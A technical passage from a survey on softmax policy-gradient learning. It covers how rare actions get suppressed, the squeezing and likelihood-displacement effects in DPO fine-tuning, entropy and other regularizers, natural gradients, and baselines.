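Removing the factor π(a) from the gradient helps when the learner needs to make an action more likely. *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (Aouali and Sakhi, 2026) studies learning from recorded recommendations with up to a million possible items. The usual importance-weighted objective is linear in π, so its gradient keeps the factor π(a), and the paper shows that training can then stall for a number of updates proportional to the number of actions. The gradient of a weighted sum of log π terms lacks this factor. For softmax policies with linear logits, the sum is also concave,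 so it has no poor local maxima. This result requires positive weights, because a negative weight turns a concave term into a convex one that can grow without limit.

### Where the removed probability goes

Lowering one action's probability raises the total probability of the others, but the gain is not spread evenly. The update raises the logit of each other action b by ηπ(b), so the most probable of them gains the most. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2024). The table shows one update, with a step size of 1, that penalizes an already rare action, D.

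| Action | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | +0.90 | 0.957 |
| B | 0.060 | +0.06 | 0.028 |
| C | 0.030 | +0.03 | 0.013 |
| D | 0.010 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

Action D loses less than one percentage point, but A gains nearly six. Most of that gain comes from B and C, which lose more than half their probability although the update did not penalize them.

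Ren and Sutherland prove that the penalized action always loses probability and that the most probable of the other actions always gains. For small steps, the softmax derivative shows what happens to any other action c. It gains only if

π(c) + π(a) > Σ_b π(b)²

The sum on the right is close to 1 when the policy strongly favours one action. In the example it is 0.81, while the left side for B is 0.07. If all actions are equally probable, every action except the penalized one gains. Penalizing an action that is already rare is especially harmful to the others, because a small π(a) makes the left side smaller.

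The researchers looked for this effect in language models, which use a softmax to choose each token (a word or part of a word). They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on recorded pairs of responses to a prompt, raising the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. They trained models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of the two responses, rephrased versions of them, unrelated sentences and random words.

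Nearly all of these log-probabilities fell during DPO, including those of the preferred responses. To find where the probability went, Ren and Sutherland recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely token at every position in each preferred response. The average total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trains only on the preferred responses, the log-probability of those responses rose by less, from −130 to −90. The DPO models were therefore concentrating probability on tokens they already favoured, whether or not those tokens formed a good response. Ren and Sutherland suggest this could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO.

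The proof of the squeezing effect covers only the penalty on the rejected response and assumes fixed features. When the preferred and rejected tokens follow the same text, the squeezing terms from the two responses cancel. The DPO update then raises the preferred token's logit, lowers the rejected token's logit by the same amount and leaves the rest unchanged. If every token had a separate logit in every context, the preferred token would always gain probability. The squeezing effect can therefore act only after the two responses diverge, unless the model's shared parameters change the other logits.

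### How a preferred response becomes less likely

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested the case in which the squeezing terms cancel. In each run, they used DPO to train a model on a single prompt with two one-token answers. The preferred answer still became less likely, which they call likelihood displacement. The table shows the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

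| Model | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Probability of preferred answer | Answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Mainly forms of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes" and "Yeah", as well as forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No" and "Never", as well as forms of "sure" |

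Shared parameters explain the result. The model computes a token's logit as the inner product of the token's vector with a hidden vector that represents the preceding text. DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. This raises the logit of every token whose vector points in a similar direction.

Suppose the vectors are (1, 0.5) for "No", (1.5, 0) for "Never" and (−1, 0.5) for "Yes". The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−0.5, 0.5). Moving the hidden vector by this amount changes the logit of "No" by −0.25, that of "Never" by −0.75 and that of "Yes" by +0.75. The logit of "No" has risen relative to that of "Never", as the training objective requires, but "Yes" has gained the most. Razin and colleagues prove that displacement becomes more severe as the vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens become more aligned.

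For longer responses, the similarity of the hidden vectors also matters. Razin and colleagues turned this into a score that can be calculated before training. They add up the hidden vectors along each response in a pair, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The log-probability of the preferred responses consistently fell further in groups with higher scores, while measures based on shared wording did not predict the falls.

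The effect can make training produce the opposite of the intended result. In another experiment, the researchers tried to make two models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model generated two responses per request, and the training data marked refusals as preferred over compliant answers. For more than 70 percent of requests, both responses were refusals, so a separate reward model picked the preferred one. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on requests held out from training.

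The models generated the pairs in this experiment, but the pairs stayed fixed while the models changed, so training continued to penalize rejected responses after they had become rare. Keeping only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall in refusals. Adding a supervised term that raises the preferred response's log-probability also prevented the fall, but raised the refusal rate less.

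A drop in the preferred response's probability can be harmless, because an equally good response may replace it. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general performance, which suggests that this displacement often does no harm. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarizes an argument that some decline is inevitable, because a model's average log-probability on samples from its starting version must fall as it moves away from that version. But this is an average over all the samples, so preferred responses could still become more likely if the rejected ones lose enough probability.

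### Limiting the negative term

DPO already contains a partial brake, a factor that shrinks the update as training raises the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's. The factor depends on this relative change, not on the rejected response's own probability. With DPO's strength parameter β at a common setting of 0.1, the factor falls only from 0.5 to 0.12 once training has made the rejected response 500 million times less likely relative to the preferred one. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, finds that this brake is often too weak for rejected responses that the model already considers unlikely.

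Ren and Sutherland reduced the squeezing effect by making the rejected responses more likely before DPO. They used supervised fine-tuning on both responses in each pair, then ran DPO as usual. With ChatGPT as the judge, the resulting model's answers beat those of the standard method in 47 percent of comparisons before DPO and 69 percent after four passes of DPO. With Claude as the judge, they won 60 percent after the four passes.

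Another approach is to lower the baseline. Suppose successful responses earn 1, failed ones earn 0, and half succeed. An average-reward baseline gives successes a weight of +0.5 and failures −0.5. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 changes these to +0.6 and −0.4. A method called AsymRE lowers the baseline in this way, and *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) interprets the change as the pull toward recorded data described earlier. But failures keep a negative weight unless the baseline falls to zero, so their logits can still fall without limit, though more slowly.

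The benefit in practice is mixed. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compared AsymRE with GRPO, a common method that uses the average reward of a group of responses as its baseline. In one off-policy setting, AsymRE averaged 48.4 across seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.4 for GRPO. AsymRE scored higher on MATH500 (79.2 versus 70.2) but lower on AMC23 (58.8 versus 63.3).

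*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* multiplies each negative update by π/μ, capped at 1, where π is the response's current probability and μ is its probability under the policy that produced the data. Once π falls below μ for a failed response, the expected penalty is again proportional to π, and the response's probability falls roughly like 1/t. Positive updates keep their full weight, so a recorded success can raise the probability of a rare response without the model having to generate it again. In tests on grade-school mathematics problems with Llama 3 8B, plain REINFORCE lost accuracy as training became more off-policy, and PPO stopped improving. DPO did better, but the tapered method achieved the highest accuracy.

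The taper acts quickly on long responses because the ratio is a product over all their tokens. If each of 200 tokens becomes 5 percent less likely, the ratio falls to about 0.00004 and the penalty almost vanishes. The method also requires the probability of each response under μ, which some training systems do not keep. *ASymPO* (2026) notes that without these probabilities, positive and negative responses can contribute to the loss on very different scales, and it rescales the contributions to keep either side from dominating.

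## Entropy bonuses and other regularizers

A regularizer adds a term to the training objective that raises the probability of rare actions, whatever their rewards, whereas tapering and lower baselines weaken a penalty before the learner applies it. The most common regularizer, an entropy bonus, limits how rare a penalized action can become under on-policy training. However, its gradient contains the same factor π(a) as the reward gradient, so it has little effect on an action that is already extremely rare. Other regularizers act strongly on such actions, but they also make the learner keep taking very bad actions.

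### The entropy gradient

The entropy of a policy is

H = −Σ_b π(b) log π(b)

It is zero when the policy always picks the same action and log K when all K actions are equally probable. The softmax derivative gives

∂H/∂θ(a) = −Σ_b π(b)(1{a = b} − π(a))(log π(b) + 1) = −π(a)[log π(a) + H]

The 1 in the last bracket of the sum drops out because the changes in probability add up to zero. With τ times the entropy added to the average reward, the exact gradient becomes

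π(a)[r(a) − τ log π(a) − (r̄ + τH)]

This is the earlier gradient with −τ log π(a) added to each action's reward. An action with probability 10⁻⁶ gets a rarity bonus of 13.8τ, but the factor π(a) reduces its effect on the logit to about 0.000014τ. As an action becomes rarer, its bonus grows only logarithmically while the factor shrinks in proportion to the probability, so the push vanishes. (Combining the bonus with the natural policy gradient removes the factor.)

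A learner with few actions can compute the entropy gradient from its logits without sampling an action. In the dispatch example, the median wait after the repair until route C was first sampled was about 1,100 rounds. An entropy bonus with τ = 0.1, switched on at the repair, raises the probability of C in every round and cuts the median wait to about 800 rounds.

### The entropy floor

Training with the bonus stops when r(a) − τ log π(a) is the same for every action. The regularized optimum is therefore

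π(a) ∝ exp(r(a)/τ)

With an entropy bonus of weight τ, the probability of an action that appears Δ′ worse than another settles at e^(−Δ′/τ) times the other's probability. If the penalty was a mistake, the action's probability recovers from this entropy floor.

With two actions, let x again be the log-odds of the penalized action a, and p its probability. Once the fault is repaired and a earns Δ more than the other action,

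dx/dt = 2p(1 − p)(Δ − τx)

At the floor, x is −Δ′/τ and the last bracket equals Δ + Δ′. Separating the variables as before gives the time to return to even odds:

T = ∫₀^(Δ′/τ) (1 + cosh y)/(Δ + τy) dy ≈ e^(Δ′/τ)/(2(Δ + Δ′))

The approximation holds when Δ′/τ is large. The table shows both values when the mistaken and true gaps are 1.

| τ | Probability of a at the floor | Approximate recovery time | Recovery time from the integral |
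|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 22,027 | 5,507 | 5,820 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 149 | 37 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 8.4 | 1.8 | 3.7 |

Raising τ from 0.1 to 0.5 makes recovery about 1,600 times faster, almost entirely because the action doesn't become as rare. The bonus's direct effect on the gradient matters much less. From the same gap of 10, the plain gradient takes 11,023 units of time, about twice as long as with τ = 0.1.

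When the floor is low, a short fault ends before the penalized action's probability reaches it. At τ = 0.1, the action needs about 24,000 units of time to come within 1 of the floor in log-odds. After a fault of 1,000 units under the plain gradient, the action's probability is 1 in 2,000, and it takes another 1,000 units to recover. With the bonus, the probability falls only to about 1 in 800 and recovers in about 270 units.

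The floor gives little protection against a large mistaken penalty, because Δ′ is in the exponent. If a fault makes an action look worse by 10 instead of 1, the floor at τ = 0.1 drops from e⁻¹⁰ to e⁻¹⁰⁰. Long horizons have a similar effect. Zabounidis and colleagues extend their theorem on unvisited states to training with an entropy bonus and give a lower limit on the action's final probability:

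exp(−r_max/(τ(1 − γ)))

Here r_max is the largest reward. For r_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.1, the limit is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. They conclude that the bonus creates a floor but cannot eliminate suppression, and that a stronger bonus protects valid actions but reduces sample efficiency. The entropy gradient in each state is also proportional to the time the learner spends there, so the bonus affects an unvisited state only through shared parameters.

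### Entropy and self-trapping

An entropy bonus can also weaken the self-trapping that occurs with three actions. The best action gains on the leader at the rate 2pΔ − qD given earlier, where p and q are the probabilities of the best and worst actions. This formula still holds if the rewards include −τ log π(a), but the best action's reward advantage over the leader rises from Δ to Δ + τ log(1/p), and the worst action's shortfall drops from D to D − τ log(1/q).

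In the earlier example, p is 0.001, q is 0.01, Δ is 0.1 and D is 0.8. Without a bonus, the log-odds of the best action fall at a rate of 0.0078. With τ = 0.1 they fall at 0.0018. With τ = 0.2 they rise at 0.0042, because the worst action is now below its floor relative to the leader. The bonus pushes it back up, which takes probability from the leader and helps the best action catch up.

### How hard five regularizers push on a rare action

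The other common regularizers penalize distance from a reference policy or limit the logits directly. Distance from a reference usually means the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which depends on the order of the two policies:

KL(π‖ref) = Σ_b π(b) log(π(b)/ref(b))

KL(ref‖π) = Σ_b ref(b) log(ref(b)/π(b))

The first averages over the learner's own actions and is the usual choice in language-model fine-tuning. The second averages over the reference policy's actions, so it becomes very large if the learner almost never chooses an action the reference often chooses. *Score-Aware Policy-Gradient and Performance Guarantees using Local Lyapunov Stability* (2023) uses the second form with softmax policies because a deterministic optimum would otherwise lie at infinite logits, where its convergence proof does not apply.

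A log barrier adds (λ/K) Σ_b log π(b) to the objective, which is the same as penalizing KL(ref‖π) with a uniform reference, apart from a constant. An L2 penalty subtracts (λ/2) Σ_b θ(b)². Differentiating each term gives its push on the logit of action a:

- entropy bonus: −λπ(a)[log π(a) + H]
- KL(π‖ref): λπ(a)[log(ref(a)/π(a)) + KL(π‖ref)]
- KL(ref‖π): λ(ref(a) − π(a))
- log barrier: λ(1/K − π(a))
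- L2 penalty: −λθ(a)

The coefficient λ corresponds to τ in the entropy bonus. The same λ has very different effects in the five formulas, so each row of the table uses a value for which, in a two-action bandit, an action whose reward is lower by 1 settles at a probability of exactly 1 percent. The reference policy gives that action a probability of 0.1. The last two columns show what happens after the action's probability has fallen to 10⁻⁶. The recovery times assume that the two rewards are now equal, so only the regularizer moves the logits.

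| Regularizer | Coefficient | Push on the logit at 10⁻⁶ | Time to rise from 10⁻⁶ to 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | 0.218 | 0.0000030 | 180,000 |
| KL(π‖ref) | 0.417 | 0.0000048 | 110,000 |
| KL(ref‖π) | 0.110 | 0.011 | 420 |
| Log barrier | 0.0202 | 0.010 | 460 |
| L2 penalty | 0.0043 | 0.030 | 260 |

At a probability of 1 percent, all five regularizers have the same strength, 0.0099. At 10⁻⁶, the entropy bonus and KL(π‖ref) have almost no effect, the log barrier and KL(ref‖π) are about as strong as they were at 1 percent, and the L2 penalty is three times as strong. In the dispatch example, a log barrier with a coefficient of 0.1 would cut the median wait for route C to about 80 rounds, compared with 800 for the entropy bonus.

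The difference matters only for an action below its floor. At the floor, each regularizer balances the on-policy penalty, so if the floors are equal, all five regularizers give the action the same initial push after a repair. An action can end up below its floor because of a bad starting policy, a run of unlucky draws or recorded penalties.

### Why a log barrier leaves no bad resting point

A log barrier also rules out stopping at a suboptimal corner. If the exact gradient is zero, then for the best action a*

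π(a*)(r(a*) − r̄) = λ(π(a*) − 1/K)

The left side is positive unless the policy is already optimal, so π(a*) must exceed 1/K. Dividing both sides by π(a*) then shows that r(a*) − r̄ is less than λ, so wherever training stops, the average reward is within λ of the best.

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) uses a log barrier to keep the logits from growing so large that the gradient vanishes while the policy is still poor. With the barrier, the number of updates needed to bring the shortfall below ε grows like 1/ε². Mei and colleagues compare this with their own bound for the plain gradient. Theirs grows only like 1/ε, but its constant depends on the best action's lowest probability during training. For a learner that starts with nearly all its probability on a bad action, this constant can matter far more than the better dependence on ε.

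### Regularizers against recorded penalties

The entropy floor can fail under recorded penalties, which do not fade as the action becomes rarer. Suppose they lower the log-odds of action a at a rate of 2w(1 − p), where w is the weight of the penalty. With two actions and a log-odds gap of L, the entropy bonus raises the log-odds at a rate of 2τp(1 − p)L. The two can balance only if

w = τpL

pL never exceeds 0.28, whatever the gap, so if w is greater than 0.28τ, the action's probability falls towards zero despite the bonus. For τ = 0.1, a weight of 0.028 is enough.

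An L2 penalty with coefficient λ always puts a floor under the penalized action's probability, because its push grows with the gap L. This push balances the recorded penalty when λL = 2w(1 − p). With w = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, they balance at a gap of about 10, or a probability of 1 in 22,000. A log barrier's push is bounded, so with two actions it produces a floor only if its coefficient is greater than 2w. For KL(ref‖π), the coefficient multiplied by ref(a) must exceed w, so this term gives little protection to actions that the reference policy rarely takes.

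### Linear convergence and its hidden constant

Experiments had suggested that entropy makes training easier even when exploration is not the problem. In *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2019), Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues argued that a more random policy can smooth the objective in some environments, which allows larger steps. To formalize this observation, Mei and colleagues proved that the regularized objective approaches its optimum at a linear rate, meaning the remaining error shrinks by at least a fixed fraction per update. Without regularization, the error cannot shrink faster than 1/t, where t is the number of updates.

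The fraction can be tiny. In their proof, each update multiplies the distance between the current logits and the optimal ones by at most

1 − τη × (smallest action probability)

With two actions, the exact factor is 1 − 2τηp(1 − p). For τ = 0.1 and a reward gap of 1, the worse action has a probability of 1 in 22,027 at the optimum. Even with the largest step size η the theorem allows, 1/τ, an update near the optimum removes only 0.009 percent of the remaining distance.

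To guarantee a rate from any start, the theorem replaces the smallest probability with a lower limit for the whole run:

c = (1/K) × e^(−1/τ) × e^(−4(M + 1/τ)√K)

M is the largest absolute value among the starting logits. For two actions that start with equal probability, c is about 8 × 10⁻⁷ at τ = 0.5 and 6 × 10⁻³⁰ at τ = 0.1. These values are much lower than the probabilities that actually occur, but they show that the result can be linear and still be of little help in predicting training time.

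The rate also describes convergence to the regularized optimum, not to the best policy. In the two-action equation for dx/dt, the term −τx speeds up the shift toward the better action only while that action is less likely, and slows it once the action is more likely. From even odds with a gap of 1, the plain gradient reduces the worse action's probability to 1 in 22,000 after about 11,000 units of time and continues to reduce it. With τ = 0.1 and the same step size, the regularized learner takes more than twice as long to get within 1 of that level in log-odds, and it never passes that level. The entropy bonus therefore helps the learner recover from a mistake but does not speed up two-action learning from even odds.

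*Global Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Softmax Policy Gradient Beyond Tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) extends linear convergence to continuous states and actions. The policies have logits that are linear in a fixed set of features, so changing one parameter can affect many states. The proof assumes that the same features can represent the regularized value of every action under every policy, up to a term that depends only on the state. It also assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps.

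The main difficulty is again keeping the policy from becoming too concentrated. With finitely many actions and a reference that gives each one positive probability, KL(π‖ref) has a finite maximum, so it cannot by itself stop the logits from growing without limit. With continuous actions and suitable features, Chen and colleagues show that the divergence goes to infinity as the parameters grow. The parameters must therefore stay bounded, because the objective improves throughout training. Trigonometric features meet the condition for this result, but piecewise-linear "hat" functions do not. The convergence rate still depends on the starting policy, so escape from a policy concentrated on bad actions may still be slow.

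### Reducing the coefficient over time

A constant τ leaves a permanent bias, so several methods start with a strong bonus and weaken it. In the simplest, from Mei and colleagues, the learner trains with the bonus until the best action is the most probable, then switches the bonus off. After that, the best action's probability stays above 1/K, and the shortfall shrinks like 1/t with a moderate constant. They give the length of the stage with the bonus as proportional to e^(1/τ) × log((τ + 1)/Δ). Because the learner does not know Δ, they suggest ending this stage when the policy stops changing.

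They say that this removes the dependence on the starting logits. It does for the second stage, but the first stage can still take very long from a bad start. The two-action equation gives a recovery time of about 80 million units from a gap of 20 when τ = 0.1 and Δ = 1, while e^(1/τ) is only about 22,000. A flat stretch near a corner could also look like convergence and end the first stage too early.

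Mei and colleagues also consider a gradual schedule, τ = αΔ/log t, with constant α > 0. Under this schedule, an action that is worse by Δ has target odds of t^(−1/α). They conjecture that in some cases the shortfall shrinks almost as fast, which would be faster than the plain 1/t rate if α is below 1. Their simulations are consistent with this conjecture. They could not complete the proof because the smallest action probability, which controls the speed of convergence, tends to zero under a successful schedule.

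Schedules that would let an action's probability fall faster than 1/t offer little protection from later faults. With α = 0.5, an action that appears worse by Δ has a probability floor of 1 in 100 million after 10,000 units of time, far below the level that on-policy penalties could reach by then. With α = 2, the floor is about 1 in 100, but an action that really is bad also stays at that level.

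Choosing such a schedule requires knowing the reward gap, Δ. *Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs* (2024) removes this requirement by lowering τ in stages. With exact gradients, and under an assumption that links the regularized and original objectives, its method comes within any chosen distance of the best policy. The problem is harder when a learner must estimate rewards from its own samples. *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) studies a different algorithm, which applies a softmax to the actions' average observed rewards and gradually becomes greedier. It does well when there are many near-optimal actions, but with a fixed number of actions, steadily lowering the temperature can make regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

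### Experiments with a vanishing L2 penalty

Aniţa and Turinici (2024), in *Convergence of a L2 regularized Policy Gradient Algorithm*, prove that the sampled update with an L2 penalty converges when the penalty coefficient exceeds the difference between the highest and lowest mean rewards, which makes the objective concave. A penalty that strong keeps the policy close to uniform. With two actions, the better one ends with a probability of at most 62 percent.

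They therefore also tested weaker penalties on 1,000 random bandits with ten actions, for 2,000 rounds each. When all actions started with equal probability, a coefficient of 0.01 performed about as well as no penalty, while a coefficient of 10 produced a poor policy. When one arbitrary action started with a logit of 5 and the rest with 0, giving it a probability of 94 percent, the coefficient of 0.01 clearly improved the average reward. With their step size of 0.05, the penalty alone would shrink that logit from 5 to 1.8 over the run. The test is fairly mild, since every other action starts with a probability of about 1 in 157.

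Another test from the same start used a coefficient of 10/(1 + 0.2t) and a step size of 1/(1 + 0.05t), where t is the round. This learner beat the unregularized one, but the result gives little evidence about a gentler decay. The penalty multiplies each existing logit by 1 minus the product of the step size and the coefficient. At t = 20 that product is exactly 1, so the update erases the starting logits and everything learned up to then, and the learner in effect restarts from nearly equal probabilities.

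Anita and Turinici (2026), in *Vanishing L2 regularization for the softmax Multi Armed Bandit*, prove convergence when the regularization coefficient tends to zero, a case that earlier convexity arguments could not handle. They also report that letting the coefficient vanish gives the penalty a numerical advantage on standard benchmarks. Recovery depends on how fast the coefficient decays. If the penalty acts in small steps and the products of step size and coefficient have a finite sum, the penalty alone can remove only a fixed fraction of any starting gap.

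### The cost in reward

A regularizer with a constant coefficient changes which policy is optimal. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (2026) recalls a general limit on the reward this costs:

λd/(1 − γ)

where d bounds the size of the regularizer. For an entropy bonus in a bandit, this is τ log K. With two actions the true loss never exceeds 0.28τ, and it is largest when the reward gap is about 1.3τ. In problems with long horizons, the limit is much higher, at 100 times τ log K for γ = 0.99.

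With two actions and equal mistaken and true gaps, the entropy bonus preserves the same probability for a wrongly penalized action as for a truly worse one. At τ = 0.1 this probability is 1 in 22,000, so the learner loses almost no reward but recovers slowly. At τ = 0.5 recovery is almost immediate, but the learner picks the worse action in 12 percent of rounds. With nine worse actions instead of one, it picks a worse action in 55 percent of rounds.

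The regularizers that can bring back very rare actions also lose the most reward when some actions are disastrous. An action's probability falls exponentially with its reward gap under an entropy bonus, but only in inverse proportion to the gap under a log barrier. Each very bad action therefore lowers expected reward under the barrier by about λ/K per round, however bad it is. With the coefficients in the table above, an action that is worse by 10 ends with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰ under the entropy bonus and 1 in 1,000 under the barrier.

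The entropy bonus also does not direct exploration to the actions that most need it. Mei and colleagues point out that entropy regularization does not depend on how uncertain the learner is about an action. If two actions have equal probabilities, they get the same bonus, even if one has given poor rewards a million times and the other has given a single poor reward.

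## Changing the gradient, the estimator or the policy's form

A log barrier or an L2 penalty pushes up the probability of a very rare action whether or not the action is good. Other methods keep the same objective but change how the learner responds to rewards. Some remove or weaken the factor π(a) in the gradient, some change the sampled update, and one replaces the softmax.

The table compares the methods on the same two-action problem. The better action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, but the better action starts with log-odds of −10, a probability of about 1 in 22,027. In the table, p is the better action's current probability and x is its log-odds. The recovery times assume known mean rewards and small steps. Because the methods scale their steps differently, only large differences in recovery time matter.

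| Method | What it changes | Rate at which x rises | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax gradient | Nothing | 2p(1 − p) | 11,023 |
| Natural policy gradient | Removes the factor π(a) | 1 | 10 |
| Natural policy gradient with an entropy bonus, τ = 0.1 | Also rewards rarity | 1 − 0.1x | 6.9 |
| Normalized gradient | Divides the gradient by its length | √2 | 7.1 |
| Escort transform, exponent 2 | Replaces e^θ with θ² | 1 | 10 |
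| Escort transform, exponent 4 | Replaces e^θ with θ⁴ | √p (1 − p) + p√(1 − p) | 290 |
| Cross-entropy update | Trains toward the best-looking action | 2(1 − p) | 5.5 |
| Alternate estimator, exact baseline | Changes only the noise | 2p(1 − p) | 11,023 |
| Delightful Policy Gradient, hard gate | Drops negative advantages | 2p(1 − p)² | 11,029 |

### The natural policy gradient with known rewards

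With exact gradients, the natural policy gradient adds ηr(a) to each logit, where η is the step size. The new policy is therefore

π_new(a) ∝ π(a) exp(ηr(a))

Mirror descent with a KL penalty gives the same update. Each step picks the policy that maximizes expected reward minus 1/η times the KL divergence from the old policy. If the better of two actions has an expected reward Δ higher than the other, its log-odds rise by ηΔ at every update, however small its probability, and a log-odds gap of L closes after L/(ηΔ) updates.

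A bad third action cannot delay recovery either, because the log-odds between two actions depend only on the rewards of those two. In the earlier three-action example, the best action overtakes the second-best after 40 updates, while the plain gradient needs more than 7,000 updates to escape at the same step size.

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, prove that the shortfall in reward shrinks by a factor of at least e^(−c) per update, where

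c = log(1 + π₁(a*)(e^(ηΔ) − 1))

This rate still depends on the best action's starting probability, π₁(a*). At a gap of 10 with η = Δ = 1, the theorem guarantees that the shortfall has halved only after about 8,900 updates, but the learner halves it in 10. The bound is loose because it fixes the probability at its starting value, while the action's actual odds grow by a factor of e at every update.

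Adding an entropy bonus of weight τ changes the rate to dx/dt = Δ − τx, and recovery from a gap of L takes

T = (1/τ) log(1 + τL/Δ)

Each update multiplies the distance to the regularized optimum by 1 − ητ, whatever the current policy. Under the plain gradient, the factor is 1 − 2τηp(1 − p), which is almost 1 near a corner. Mei and colleagues credit this combination's exponential convergence to earlier work, including *Fast global convergence of natural policy gradient methods with entropy regularization* by Cen and colleagues. The bonus also acts soon enough to protect an action during a fault. With τ = 0.1 and a mistaken gap of 1, the action comes within 1 of its entropy floor in 23 units of time, compared with 24,000 under the plain gradient.

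### Neural replicator dynamics and changing rewards

Neural replicator dynamics trains each logit of a neural network in proportion to its action's advantage. Garg and colleagues point out that this is their own update without the policy weighting, and dropping the weighting makes it more aggressive. For a single state with a separate logit for each action, it reduces to the natural policy gradient and to Hedge. Hedge did better than the plain gradient when Hennes and colleagues switched the opponent's choice in matching pennies.

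That advantage depends on knowing what every action would have earned. If a fault makes an action look worse by 1 for 1,000 units of time, neural replicator dynamics reduces its probability to about e^(−1000). A learner that had to draw the action to discover that the fault had been fixed would practically never draw it. Neural replicator dynamics therefore needs a good value estimate for actions it no longer takes.

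### How sampling can make a mistake permanent

A learner that sees only the reward of the action it draws must divide by that action's probability to estimate the natural gradient. The drawn action's logit changes by

η(R − b)/π(A)

Take the two-action test from even odds, with a step size of 1 and a baseline b of −1. The worse action pays 0, which is above the baseline, so drawing it makes it more likely. If the learner keeps drawing it, the better action's probability goes from 0.5 to 0.119, 0.042, 0.015 and 0.0055, and from then on falls by a factor of about e each time. The chance of never drawing the better action is

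(1 − 0.5)(1 − 0.119)(1 − 0.042)(1 − 0.015) … ≈ 0.41

An infinite product of this kind is positive exactly when the subtracted probabilities have a finite sum. Here they shrink geometrically, so the sum is finite and about two learners in five draw the worse action forever. The plain gradient avoids this because its probabilities shrink only like 1/t, so their sum is infinite and the product is zero.

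*Beyond variance reduction* proves that this failure has positive probability for any negative fixed baseline and any constant step size. In 100 runs of 200 steps each, with a baseline of −1, 5 percent of learners settled on the wrong action at the smallest of three step sizes, 14 percent at the middle one and 22 percent at the largest.

In the recovery test, the exact update with a step size of 1 recovers from a gap of 10 in 10 steps. When the same learner updates from sampled actions instead, it has a 99.993 percent chance of never drawing the better action.

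### The committal rate

Mei and colleagues turn this argument into a general test. Suppose a learner draws action a in every round, whatever its policy. The committal rate of a is the largest α for which the combined probability of the other actions falls at least as fast as 1/t^α, where t is the number of rounds. They prove that a learner is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if every inferior action has a committal rate of at most 1.

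With positive rewards and no baseline, the plain softmax gradient has a committal rate of exactly 1. The natural policy gradient and the normalized gradient have an infinite rate, because each time an action is drawn, its logit rises by at least a roughly constant amount. Both methods converge exponentially fast with exact gradients, but with sampled actions they can settle on any action.

A low committal rate is necessary for learning the best action, but it is not sufficient. A learner that never updates has a committal rate of zero and learns nothing. A natural-gradient learner whose baseline exceeds every reward lowers the probability of whichever action it samples, so its policy never converges.

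Mei and colleagues also prove a trade-off between speed and certainty for learners that meet two conditions. Drawing the best action every time must raise its probability at least as much as any other sequence of draws would, and the learner must commit to the best action no faster than to some inferior one. If such a learner has any chance of converging to a single action faster than 1/t, it is not certain to reach the best policy. The theorem assumes noise-free rewards, so the trade-off comes from choosing which action to observe rather than from estimating its reward.

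They suggest running several fast learners and keeping the best. If two runs in five fail, five independent runs all fail about 1 percent of the time. Extra runs help much less when every copy starts from the same bad policy. At a gap of 10, you would need about 9,600 copies for an even chance that one of them ever draws the better action.

### What a baseline repairs

A baseline between the two rewards prevents the failure in the two-action case. With b = 0.5, drawing the worse action lowers its logit by at least 0.5, so a learner with a step size of 1 closes a logit gap of 10 within about 20 rounds, even if it never draws the better action. The baseline works because it gives the learner evidence it otherwise lacks that an action better than the leader exists.

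With more actions, the baseline must be above the second-best reward to give the same guarantee. *Beyond variance reduction* tested three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0 and starting logits of 0, 3 and 5. With the baseline that minimizes variance, some of 15 runs settled on the action with reward 0.7, because that baseline can be below 0.7. No runs settled on that action with the same baseline plus 0.5, or with the policy's average reward as the baseline.

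*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* proves that the average-reward baseline makes the sampled natural gradient converge to the best policy with probability one. The baseline keeps the learner from committing permanently to a worse action, but the learner can still take a long time to draw the better one. In the two-action test with this baseline, drawing the worse action raises the better action's log-odds by only about ηp. With noise-free rewards and a step size of 1, the learner needs about 11,000 rounds on average to draw the better action from a log-odds gap of 10. Smaller steps bring the average closer to 22,000.

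When rewards are noisy, a single lucky draw of a rare bad action could raise its logit by thousands. The convergence proof therefore uses the step size

η = π(A)|r(A) − r̄|/(8R²)

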